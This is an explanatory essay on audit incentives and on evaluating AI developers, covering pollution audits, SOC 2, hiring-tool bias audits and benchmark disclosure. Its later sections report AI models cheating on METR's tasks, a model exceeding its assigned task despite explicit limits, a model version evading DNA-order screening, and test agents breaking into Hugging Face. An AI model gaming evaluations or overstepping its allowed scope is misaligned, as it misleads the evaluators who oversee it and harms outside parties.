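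Accuracy pay started a year later, so its effect is easier to see. When it began, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump under the old rules. This comparison was not randomized, though. Every auditor under the new rules got accuracy pay at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have contributed to the jump.

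The accuracy payments also seem too small to explain honest work by themselves. Taking the measurements cost a typical auditor about 26,000 rupees more than making them up, but the highest accuracy payment was only 17,500 rupees more than the lowest. Auditors may also have worried that the regulator would strike them off or that they would get no more factories to audit under the scheme.

New York's garages also had a fixed price, but drivers still chose the garage, and garages competed by being lenient. Fixing the fee alone would therefore probably not have been enough in Gujarat, although the two settings differ in so many ways that this is only weak evidence.

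The results cover two years, too short a time to show whether the auditors would have stayed honest. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could fade, for instance if the people doing the back-checks began to collude with the auditors. A permanent scheme would also need permanent funding. The researchers estimate the cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefits of lower pollution at about $7,300, but call these numbers "far from definitive".

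### What should an auditor be paid for?

Accuracy pay in Gujarat rewarded auditors for agreeing with an independent measurement, whether the result was good or bad for the factory. A government could instead pay auditors for each violation they catch, as audit contests and bug bounties pay testers for each flaw. Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, built a mathematical model of AI auditing in which paying per violation fails.

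The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, which try out strategies and tend to copy whoever is doing better. In the main example, a careful auditor spends 1 unit more than a lazy one and has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, while a lazy auditor never catches one. The government can't tell the two apart, and paying both the same amount gives auditors no reason to be careful.

The companies, however, can see how good their auditor is before they decide whether to cut corners. A company can choose to be safe always, never, or only when its auditor is careful. The table shows what auditors earn, after costs, when the government's payment is 1.2 units.

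| How companies behave | Payment for catches: careful auditor | Payment for catches: lazy auditor | Payment unless the auditor misses something: careful auditor | Payment unless the auditor misses something: lazy auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only with a careful auditor | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most. When companies behave well in front of careful auditors, a careful auditor catches nothing and loses the money it spent on being careful. A larger reward for each catch doesn't help, because the auditor still has no catches. Auditors therefore learn to be lazy, and companies keep cutting corners.

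Bova et al. propose "Vigilant Incentives", in which the government pays every auditor but takes the money back if it discovers that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. Careful auditors then get paid for deterring unsafe behaviour even when they catch nobody, while lazy auditors lose their payment because they miss their clients' unsafe behaviour. The scheme doesn't work perfectly even in the paper's model. If every company is safe, lazy auditors earn more than careful ones, so auditors can become complacent and companies can return to unsafe behaviour.

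The proposal also assumes that the government finds out about every miss. Suppose it finds out only some of the time. A lazy auditor then keeps the payment whenever its mistake stays hidden, and being careful is worthwhile only if

payment × chance that a miss comes to light > extra cost of a careful audit.

If the government pays each auditor 1.2 units and being careful costs the auditor 1 unit extra, the government would have to discover more than 83% of misses. If it discovered only 20%, it would have to pay each auditor more than five times that extra cost, which would make the scheme very expensive. A government that can discover nearly every miss may not need many auditors. Bova et al. accept that the government would need to monitor AI companies independently. Back-checks are one way to do this, since they can expose a bad audit before anybody gets hurt.

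In Bova et al.'s model, the alternative scheme survived when 10% of the payments went to rewarding catches but collapsed at 20%, so even a modest reward can undermine it. The scheme also worked less well with 10 AI companies than with 50, which is discouraging because only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems. The model uses no data from real auditors, and its results depend on companies knowing how careful their auditor is. A developer that has worked with an auditor for several weeks probably has a good idea.

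The model doesn't count against bug bounties, because a company that offers one wants to hear about flaws and doesn't expect to be penalized for them. It therefore has less reason to hide flaws or to behave well only while it is being watched. Bova et al. warn that this could change if a regulator began to punish companies for the flaws bounty hunters found. Auditors paid for each flaw they find would also be tempted to exaggerate minor problems, especially once serious ones became rare.

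### How nine other industries divide the work

Governments can also do audits themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems, mostly American, to see when governments do this. The systems cover civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, electricity networks and government contractors. For each one, the paper examines who designed the audit, who collected the evidence and who judged it.

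Public bodies did more of the work where a failure could badly hurt outsiders, people understood the risks poorly, checking was expensive, auditors had to see sensitive information, or the industry had only a few large companies. In aviation, public officials are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, which are numerous and less dangerous, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks the auditors. Private firms also do most of the work on company accounts.

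Stein and colleagues turned this pattern into a three-step rule. A government should first ask how critical the audit is, based on the risks, the cost of checking and the sensitivity of the information. It should then ask who has, or could build, the necessary staff, skills and access. Finally, it should choose the kind of auditor that fits both answers. A highly critical audit calls for a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints. The audited company should choose its own auditor only when people understand the risks well and the tests are standardised.

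One proposal for advanced AI recommends that public bodies take part directly in tests that need access to a model's internals or could reveal dangerous information, such as how to misuse the model for a cyberattack. Under public supervision, private firms could examine a company's management and security and run simpler tests from the outside. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees to do the public share of the work.

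Stein and colleagues describe what governments do in nine cases, but they did not measure whether the audits worked. Public bodies may be more involved in aviation for historical or political reasons, and some of the measures are rough, such as counting news results to gauge public concern. The researchers also note that auditors appointed by a public body can have conflicts of interest if they sell consulting too. The cases are most useful for showing that letting companies choose their auditors is not the only workable arrangement, even in very technical industries.

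### Should someone else assign AI auditors?

Under both the White House accord and the Illinois law, the developer hires its own auditor. If an outside body assigned auditors for fixed terms, a developer could not threaten to replace one that reported problems, so the auditor would not risk losing future profits from that client. The outside body could also set the length and scope of each audit, so demanding evaluators would not lose work to undemanding ones.

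Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A moderately thorough audit, at the second AI Assurance Level, is estimated to cost at least $1 million. At that price, auditing all six companies that signed the accord would cost $6 million a year. The companies could pay fixed contributions into a pool, as long as they had no say in which auditor received the money.

A shortage of suitable auditors is a bigger problem. In Gujarat, choosing auditors at random made sense because any certified team could take the same measurements. An AI auditor who excels at finding security holes may know nothing about biological weapons. Suppose eight firms can do a particular audit, but three already sell services to the developer, two rely on it for free computing power and two are fully booked. Only one is left, so the auditor can't be chosen at random.

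Stein and colleagues suggest that a public body appoint firms from a pool according to their expertise. This would avoid bad matches, but it would give that body a lot of discretion, and developers would have a strong incentive to lobby it. Random selection from all the qualified firms would be harder to influence, where there are enough of them.

Auditors also need time to learn how a developer works. In the earlier worked example, learning about a new client added 30% to the cost of the first audit. Changing auditors every year would add that 30% every year, whereas a three-year term would add an average of 10% a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complicated settings. But a longer term also gives the auditor's staff more time to become friendly with the client or to start hoping for a job there.

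Back-checks of AI audits would be harder than in Gujarat, where two people could measure the same chimney and compare numbers. A second audit team would need the same version of the model and similar access, and two honest teams might still disagree about how dangerous an answer was. With only six audits a year, repeating 20% would mean repeating about one. Repeating a random sample of the tests within every audit would make more sense, because it would take less of the specialists' time and check every auditor.

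Even an assigned auditor learns little if the developer can withhold records or supply a weaker version of the model. The body that assigns auditors would therefore also need the power to demand access, which neither random assignment nor pooled funding provides.

Assigning auditors may be less necessary when there are few of them, because each has a valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets can encourage better audits, but say recent American experience shows that concentration is not enough without oversight. The Fitch study also supports the reputation argument, but only weakly, because its results are disputed.

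The companies that signed the accord could try having auditors assigned to them without waiting for a law. Each could hire its own auditor for most of the work and let an independent body assign a second auditor to repeat some of the most important tests. Six companies are too few for a proper experiment, but if the assigned auditors kept finding serious flaws that the hired ones had missed or left out of their reports, the companies would have a hard time defending their right to choose their own auditors.

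## How does an audit become a formality?

Even an auditor whom the client can't replace will write an empty report if the job is only to confirm that the right documents exist. An audit can become this kind of checkbox audit without anyone lying. The client and the auditor can both save money by cutting the work a little at a time, while the customer receives a report that looks much the same as before.

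### How the work shrinks

Imagine a software company with five systems that hold customers' data. There is a 20% chance that one of them has a serious flaw, which is equally likely to be in any of the five. A careful auditor would need 200 hours to test them all and would find an existing flaw 60% of the time.

The company could start by leaving two of its five systems out of the audit. Its staff would have fewer questions to answer, the auditor would have less to do, and a clean report on the other three would still be truthful. Next, the two sides could agree on criteria that cover only whether the company has certain procedures, so the auditor would read policies instead of testing whether anyone follows them. The auditor could then save most of the remaining time by reusing another client's report, including its descriptions of tests. The figures below are invented.

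| What the auditor does | Hours | Cost at $150 an hour | Detection rate | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests all five systems | 200 | $30,000 | 60% | 9% |
| Tests three systems | 120 | $18,000 | 36% | 14% |
| Reads the policies for three systems | 40 | $6,000 | 6% | 19% |
| Copies another client's report | 10 | $1,500 | 0% | 20% |

If customers ask only whether the company has a report, the company has little reason to pay $30,000 for the careful audit. It could buy the copied report for $5,000, and the auditor would still make $3,500 on ten hours' work.

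Only the copying is clearly dishonest. Leaving a system out of the audit makes sense if it holds nothing sensitive, and the auditor can disclose the omission in the report. But as with Trail of Bits' review of Balancer, the disclosure helps only the customers who read the report.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

Businesses that buy software in the United States often ask the seller for a SOC 2 report on how it protects customers' data. Only certified public accountants (CPAs) can issue one, and they follow standards set by their professional body, the AICPA. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* explains that a report can cover the security, availability and processing integrity of a company's systems, and the confidentiality and privacy of the information in them. A report need not cover all five.

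The accountant gives an opinion on the company's controls, the rules and mechanisms meant to keep data safe. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

Suppose a company's rule is that employees lose access to its systems within a day of leaving. An accountant can judge the rule's design by reading it, but to find out whether it works, they have to check when some former employees' accounts closed. If one former employee in ten still has access, a random sample of 25 has a 93% chance of including at least one of them, while a sample of five has a 41% chance. Asking a manager is quicker than checking even five accounts, and Journal of Accountancy warns that rushed or heavily automated reports may rely too much on the client's word.

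In a SOC 2 audit, the accountant writes a detailed report, and the customer is supposed to read it and decide whether the controls suit their needs. The AICPA's podcast *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* points out that SOC 2 isn't a certificate, though many people talk about it as one. A customer who asks only whether the seller "has SOC 2" misses most of what the accountant found.

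Accountants restrict SOC 2 reports to people who know enough about the company and its services to understand them. The restriction also keeps details of the company's defences away from attackers. But a customer seldom sees the same accountant's reports on other companies because of it, and so is unlikely to notice when two reports are identical.

### Reports in days instead of months

Dozens of companies now sell software that helps clients prepare for a SOC 2 examination. Clients used to send their accountant screenshots and spreadsheets, but the software connects to their systems and collects the evidence automatically. This can improve an audit. If a company has 500 laptops, the software may be able to check the encryption settings on all of them, while an accountant working by hand might check 25.

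The vendors advertise speed. Some promise "compliance" within weeks or even hours, although accountants never use that word in a SOC 2 examination. Sean Linton, an audit partner who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, says mid-sized accounting firms face "intense fee pressures". A firm that wants to spend longer on a client has to explain why the extra time is worth paying for.

Most vendors are not accounting firms and can't sign the reports, so some send their customers to a network of accountants, often at small firms. An auditor with 300 clients who each found the firm separately loses very little if one leaves. But if a single software vendor referred 240 of those clients, and would send future business elsewhere after a dispute, the auditor could eventually lose 80% of its income. DeAngelo's argument that auditors with many clients are more independent fails if one company can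 redirect most of those clients.

Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists other arrangements that can threaten an accountant's independence or break professional rules. A vendor might set the examination fee as part of a package, impose a deadline, make the accountant pay for access to evidence, or advertise a "100% pass rate". The article is guidance for accountants and doesn't estimate how often these arrangements occur.

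The accountants who complain about quick reports have their own business to protect. One of them, Terry O'Brien, works for Schellman, the assessment firm whose chief executive wants minimum qualifications for AI auditors. O'Brien says that any five reports from some firms are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". The vendors reply that they have made SOC 2 cheaper to prepare for and opened it to more companies, which helps start-ups that could not otherwise sell to large customers.

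### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous author accused one of these vendors, Delve, of helping to produce fake reports. Two students who had left MIT founded Delve in 2023, promising that its AI would get companies through the process in days. It raised $32 million in July 2025 at a $300 million valuation. In December 2025, according to Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*, an anonymous sender emailed Delve's clients a spreadsheet that allegedly contained hundreds of leaked SOC 2 reports.

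A writer using the name DeepDelver alleged that Delve had fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests that never took place, and that its clients' reports came from "Indian certification mills". Corporate Compliance Insights reports the further claim that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, down to their grammatical errors. Draft reports allegedly included prewritten conclusions and test procedures.

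In *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denied the allegations and said that it does not issue reports. It said that its software collects information, while independent, licensed auditors test the controls and write the final opinion. Customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. Delve also said that the sample board minutes and policies were starting points for customers to edit, and that reports overlap because companies adopt the same standard controls.

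That last point is partly reasonable. Two companies may both require a second login step for administrators, and there are few ways to describe it. But they are unlikely to face the same risks, need the same sample sizes and get the same results from every test. Shared descriptions of controls are therefore weak evidence of fraud, and identical test results would be much stronger.

Delve itself says that customers receive a draft report to edit before the auditor tests the controls. Some early drafting is reasonable, because the customer knows its own systems best and can describe them before the tests, but the auditor's findings should not be written until the tests are done. The dispute therefore depends heavily on which parts of the drafts Delve filled in and what the auditors did afterwards.

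About two weeks after the first reply, Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, went further in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, writing that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, had stopped any automation that interacted with audits, and was offering customers free repeat audits. These changes are serious, but they don't amount to an admission of fraud. Kaushik also said that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen its data and used it in a smear campaign.

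The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. Several customers moved to competitors or commissioned new checks. One of them, the dictation company Wispr Flow, investigated its own security and found gaps "between policy and implementation". A checkbox audit would miss such gaps. But many companies would find some if they looked hard, so the discovery doesn't prove that anyone faked Wispr Flow's report.

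The allegations remain unproven, and Sherry notes speculation that the anonymous author has ties to a competitor. But whoever is right, the case has exposed a weakness. Customers accepted these reports for months as evidence of good security, and the doubts began only when someone compared hundreds of them.

### Comparing reports

Before the Delve affair, accountants already had a system for catching bad work. Firms in the AICPA's programme must have another accountant review their work every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). But a reviewer who opens only one SOC 2 file can miss copying, because a copied report may look professional by itself.

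In May 2026 the AICPA told reviewers to look more closely at firms that produce reports unusually quickly. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, a reviewer can compare the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests in several of a firm's examinations, often about five. If these are identical from one examination to the next, the examinations do not meet professional standards. The firm may then have to change how it controls quality or pay an outsider to review its finished work.

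Five reports are enough to expose a firm that copies everything. If a firm copies only one report in five, a random selection of five has a 26% chance of including at least two copies. Software could cheaply compare all of a firm's reports instead, which would make copying much harder to hide. This comparison would not catch an accountant who invented different results for each client.

### When employers decide whether the law applies

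A law can require an audit and still leave most of the important decisions to the company. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation.

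The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each race and sex category. This is the rate at which the tool selects people in that category, divided by the rate for the category with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

The ratio is easy to understand, but it can hide a lot. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two kinds of job.

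| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering jobs | 40 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Office jobs | 20 | 40 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 60 | 60 | 1.00 |

An auditor who pools the jobs will report perfect equality, even though the tool favours men for one job and women for the other. A tool that picked candidates at random would also tend to score close to 1, because the ratio doesn't measure whether the tool chooses people who can do the work. And a poor score doesn't make the tool unlawful under Local Law 144, which sets no minimum. (Other discrimination laws still apply.)

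The city's rules specify what the auditor must report and what data to use, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor might test the software directly, while another might only do the arithmetic on a spreadsheet from the employer.

These weaknesses matter only if an audit takes place. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) says that employers have "unfettered discretion" to decide whether the law covers them. It cites Groves and colleagues, who counted only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

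The discretion comes from how the law defines a hiring tool, which is software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the software's score is the only factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule a person. A recruiter might see a score of 42 out of 100 and reject the candidate. If the employer believes the recruiter gave the candidate's CV as much weight as the score, it can conclude that the law doesn't apply. An outsider would find it very hard to prove otherwise.

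An employer also has a good reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool. It saves the audit fee and avoids publishing a ratio, such as 0.75, that rejected candidates might use against it in a discrimination case. Candidates who find no audit on its website can't tell whether the employer uses no hiring software, uses software that the law doesn't cover, or is breaking the law.

We therefore can't tell from the nineteen published audits how many employers disobeyed. Some employers may have stopped using such tools, which would partly explain the low count. The city could have avoided much of this uncertainty by requiring every employer above a certain size to state whether it uses hiring software and to explain any exemption it claims. It would be easier for the city to investigate a false statement than an employer that had published nothing.

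Some of the work is now automated here too. Eticas, an audit firm, built software to help employers comply. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe the law's tests as a minimum and discuss problems with how reliable the data is and which groups it includes. Both work for Eticas, which would gain from broader requirements. Their warning about data is still important, because software will calculate a precise ratio even from bad records.

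### Platforms and management systems

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives companies less room to avoid an audit. It requires very large online platforms to pay for independent audits of whether they comply with the act. The European Commission decides which platforms count as very large, so a social network can't exempt itself, as an employer in New York can.

But compliance can be hard to define. The act requires these platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, such as risks to children. An auditor can easily confirm that a platform has written a risk assessment. Judging whether it missed something important takes much more time and knowledge, and two honest auditors may disagree. If the platform can satisfy its auditor with a long document, it may put more effort into writing one than into reducing the risks.

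ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, has a similar limit. To be certified, an organisation needs a working system for managing its use or development of AI, including policies, assigned responsibilities and a process for assessing risks. The certificate covers that system, within a stated scope, and doesn't mean that anyone has tried to jailbreak the organisation's models, measured their errors or tested them for dangerous abilities.

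A company could follow its risk process faithfully, and hold an accurate certificate saying so, yet still release a dangerous model because its staff misjudged the danger. The certificate is useful to a customer who wants to know whether somebody at a supplier is responsible for AI risks, but finding out whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice requires a test of the chatbot. People could also confuse certifying a process with testing a system under the White House accord, which doesn't define what an auditor is.

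### The case for checklists

A short checklist can be a good use of money. If every auditor asks the same questions, customers can compare the answers, and small companies can afford to take part. Checklists are also good at catching gross neglect. Even a non-expert can see there is a problem if a company can't produce a list of people with administrator access.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies each have a serious security flaw, and 50 of those flaws are as obvious as missing backups or shared passwords. If every company went through a $5,000 checklist that catches 90% of the obvious flaws and none of the others, it would identify 45 flawed companies, at about $111,000 each. A $30,000 audit that catches 60% of all the flaws would identify 120, at $250,000 each. The checklist finds flawed companies more cheaply and is a sensible place to start, but about 16% of the companies that pass it would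 still have a serious flaw, compared with about 9% of those that pass the audit.

An audit starts to become a formality when customers treat a cheap check as if it were an expensive one. Companies whose systems have subtle flaws then have no reason to buy a better audit, because their customers are already satisfied and the audit might find the flaws.

Checklists are most useful when a careless company could fail them. That depends on what each item asks.

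| An item that needs only a document | An item that needs a result |
|---|---|
| Is there a policy on removing access when staff leave? | When did 25 former employees, chosen by the auditor, lose access? |
| Does the company make backups? | Can its staff restore the data from a date the auditor picks? |
| Does the AI developer have a red team? | Which attacks did the team try on the current model, and how many planted flaws did it find? |
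| Is there a plan for handling reports of dangerous answers? | How long did staff take to act on a report the auditor sent without warning? |

The questions on the right take longer to answer, and the client can't answer them all in advance. They also produce numbers or dates that a second auditor could check. A client that chooses the questions can leave out the systems it worries about, so somebody who relies on the answers should help set the scope, and the report's first page should state what the auditor did not examine.

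Auditors could also publish how often clients fail each item. If 500 companies in a row passed a test of whether former employees had lost access, a customer should first suspect the test, though all 500 may have been careful. Gujarat's factory audits also had a very high pass rate for smoke, and many of the passes were false. A pass rate can't show which companies are at fault, but it is a quick way to decide which items and auditors to check again.

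## Who decides which results are published?

Even a demanding audit can leave the public uninformed if the developer sees the results first and publishes only the ones it likes. In theory, buyers should not be fooled by this. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued in 1981 that a seller who can prove a product's quality gains little by hiding bad news, because buyers will assume the worst about anyone who keeps quiet.

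Suppose testers give every AI model a safety score, all scores from 0 to 100 are equally likely, and at first only developers who score above 50 publish. Readers will guess that a silent developer scored about 25, so every silent developer who scored above 25 would look better by publishing. Once they publish, readers' guess about the rest falls to 12.5, which gives more developers a reason to publish. In the end, only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing.

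Something like this may have happened with cars. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay that calls for independent testing of AI models, points to Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings since 1997. Carmakers at first complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating. Five months later a Volvo earned it, and manufacturers now volunteer for testing because good ratings sell cars. Buyers know the test exists and can read the results, so they can wonder why a car has no rating.

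### When silence isn't suspicious

People who read about AI safety often don't know which tests took place. Suppose half of the developers in the example never commissioned a test, and nobody can prove that they didn't. A silent developer may now have a bad score or no score at all. If tested developers keep quiet below a score of t, readers should value a silent developer at

t = (50 + (t/100) × (t/2)) / (1 + t/100).

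Suppose the quality of models is spread evenly from 0 to 100, tests measure it accurately, and half of developers have no test. Buyers can't tell whether a developer without a published score has no test or is hiding a low score, so they assume its model is average for that group. The untested models average 50, and the hidden scores average half the cutoff below which developers hide them. The cutoff equals the average of the whole group when it is about 41, so any developer with a lower score can hide it and be treated as if it had scored 41. Even if only one developer in ten had no test, scores below about 24 would stay hidden.

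AI testing is often this hard to observe. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved in testing an unreleased model know which developer they are working with, and that they refer to it by a codename. This protects companies' plans and probably helps METR get access, but it also prevents outsiders from counting the tests.

Readers also need to understand the results. If developers measure safety differently, readers may not be able to tell a good score from a mediocre one. A developer with a good score then gains little by publishing it, so readers can infer little about a developer's results from its decision not to publish.

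### Shopping for a clean report

Private tests are most misleading when a developer can repeat them until it gets a result it likes. Suppose an audit catches a serious flaw 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A flawed system then has a 40% chance of passing one audit. If the developer privately commissions three audits, all three will catch the flaw only 22% of the time. The other 78% of the time, the developer will have at least one clean report to publish.

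The table assumes that 20% of systems are flawed.

| What the developer does | Chance of this outcome if the system is flawed | Chance of a flaw after this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Commissions one audit and publishes a clean report | 40% | 9% |
| Commissions three audits and publishes one clean report | 78% | 16% |
| Commissions three audits and publishes three clean reports | 6% | 2% |

A reader who sees a single clean report can't tell whether the developer commissioned one audit or three, and may put the chance that the system is flawed at 9% when it is 16%. Shopping for a clean report is also fairly cheap. If a developer with a flawed system stops at the first clean report or after three attempts, it pays for about two audits on average.

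Every auditor in this example is honest, but shopping still works because they miss different flaws. If all three always missed the same ones, a second audit would never differ from the first, and the developer would gain nothing from it.

In Skreta and Veldkamp's model of credit ratings, *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, the seller of an asset sees several ratings and discloses only the most favourable. Suppose an asset deserves a 70. If it is simple, three agencies might give it 69, 70 and 71, and buyers see the 71. If it is complicated, they might give it 55, 70 and 85, and buyers see the 85. Published ratings therefore rise as assets get more complicated, even though each agency is right on average. More competition among agencies makes the problem worse, because the seller has more ratings to choose from.

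Skreta and Veldkamp's model is meant to explain why sellers had paid for ratings since the 1970s but the upward bias appeared much later. They blame the growing complexity of the assets. They also quote Tom McGuire, a former head of Moody's, acknowledging that a bank that disagreed with Moody's could "try its luck with a competitor like S&P". This is good evidence that banks shopped for ratings, but it doesn't show how much ratings rose as a result.

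AI systems are at least as hard to rate as complicated securities. A model's "time horizon" is roughly how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model often cheated. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. A developer free to choose which figure to publish could use the longest to impress customers or the shortest to reassure a regulator.

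A rater that publishes without an invitation takes the choice of what to publish away from the company it rates, as Moody's and Standard & Poor's did with corporate bonds. METR has done something similar with AI. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which took no part in them. But uninvited testers have to wait until a model is public, and if the developer keeps the weights private, they have only the access a customer has.

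Skreta and Veldkamp also considered having investors commission the ratings. That would reduce the bias, but it could destroy the market for ratings altogether.

### Choosing among 27 versions

Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, shows people answers from two unnamed models, asks which is better, and turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests and found that the Arena had let a few companies test many versions of their models in private and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions in a single month before it released Llama 4.

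Picking the best of many scores can inflate the result through luck alone. If 27 versions were equally good and chance spread their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best would score about 20 points too high on average. In practice some versions are better than others, and a developer is entitled to release its best one. The Arena could remove most of the luck by scoring the chosen version again with new votes. Singh and colleagues also found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one available to customers.

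Private testing gave companies data as well as a choice of which scores to publish. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 models with publicly available weights together received less than a third. In an experiment, training a model mostly on Arena data raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. A company could therefore improve its ranking by learning what Arena voters like, without making its model better at anything else.

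Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit each company to testing perhaps three versions at once. Under the same assumptions as before, the best of three equally good versions would still score about 8 points too high, so the limit helps but publishing every score matters more. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than rival models. They had an interest in the answer, but they also entered private versions themselves to measure the advantage.

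### Changing the test

A developer that publishes every score can still change how it runs the test. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes how developers ran SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of them and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4, it used all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned off the model's reasoning. For Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning on and averaged scores over 25 attempts, then went back to five for Opus 4.7. OpenAI used only 477 of the tasks.

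Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 tasks, or 80%. If the 23 tasks that OpenAI left out are all among its failures, omitting them raises its score to 84%. The choice of scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, can make a bigger difference. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model.

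The essay on SWE-bench offers an innocent explanation. The weeks before a launch are chaotic, and if some runs fail, staff may report the ones that worked instead of starting again. The essay presents no evidence that developers chose a set-up because it gave a better score, but readers can't rule this out unless the developer fixed the method in advance.

Developers also choose which benchmarks to mention. Baack et al. (2026) argue that the ones in launch announcements are probably selected from a larger set of internal tests to show off a model's particular strengths.

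### Contracts that give developers a say

Outside testers don't always control their own reports. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published. METR said at the time that no other report on its website had needed such approval. OpenAI's teams also had to approve the report on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was only to protect confidential information. It said it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review, and that it could freely publish anything based only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

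A developer's right to block a report can affect what evaluators write even if the developer never uses it. An evaluator who expects an objection may, without being asked, leave out a criticism they can't fully prove.

METR obtained better terms for a study of how companies use AI agents internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and none could veto the public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually frank about the remaining limits. Companies could remove private information about themselves, and METR disclosed a removal only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It said its need for good working relationships had affected these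 decisions.

Any company could also leave without METR telling the public. If a fifth company had joined, disliked its private draft and withdrawn, the published report would look the same, and readers would have no reason to think less of that company than of one METR had never approached.

### System cards and the testers' own accounts

Developers usually describe outside tests in system cards. Some testers also publish their own accounts, which can differ from the system cards in ways that are easy to miss.

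OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states in its introduction that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR wrote that it did not believe Sol, the most capable of the three, reached the higher "Critical" threshold. Both statements may be true, but METR's doesn't confirm OpenAI's. METR also detected Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software.

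OpenAI's introduction acknowledges that the models have "High" capability in biology and chemistry, and says that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. SecureBio, a specialist tester, reports in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that Sol scored higher on three of its four knowledge benchmarks than any model it had tested before. A less restricted version also found a way to evade some of the systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA, though SecureBio thought a criminal would find the method inconvenient. These findings about the model's capabilities support OpenAI's "High" rating, but they don't show whether the safeguards work.

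Testers sometimes can't check the final version of a developer's safeguards. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it said it had fixed a problem with its safeguards and that its own external red-teaming had confirmed the fix. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute could not verify that the final version worked.

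System cards can contain bad news. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes one in which OpenAI reported that the British institute had seen the model go beyond its assigned task in a minority of cases, even with explicit limits. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 disclosed that Apollo Research had refused to give a formal assessment. In both cases, the developer published the document and decided how much of the tester's work to include.

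Anthropic has also let METR criticise its reasoning in public. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. After seeing private material, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR published both its original review and an updated one, and explained the changes, so readers can check whether the criticism became milder.

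### The Hugging Face investigation

The most detailed public example of these arrangements dates from July 2026, when AI agents that were supposed to be taking an OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research would assess the agents' behaviour and publish the terms of their work.

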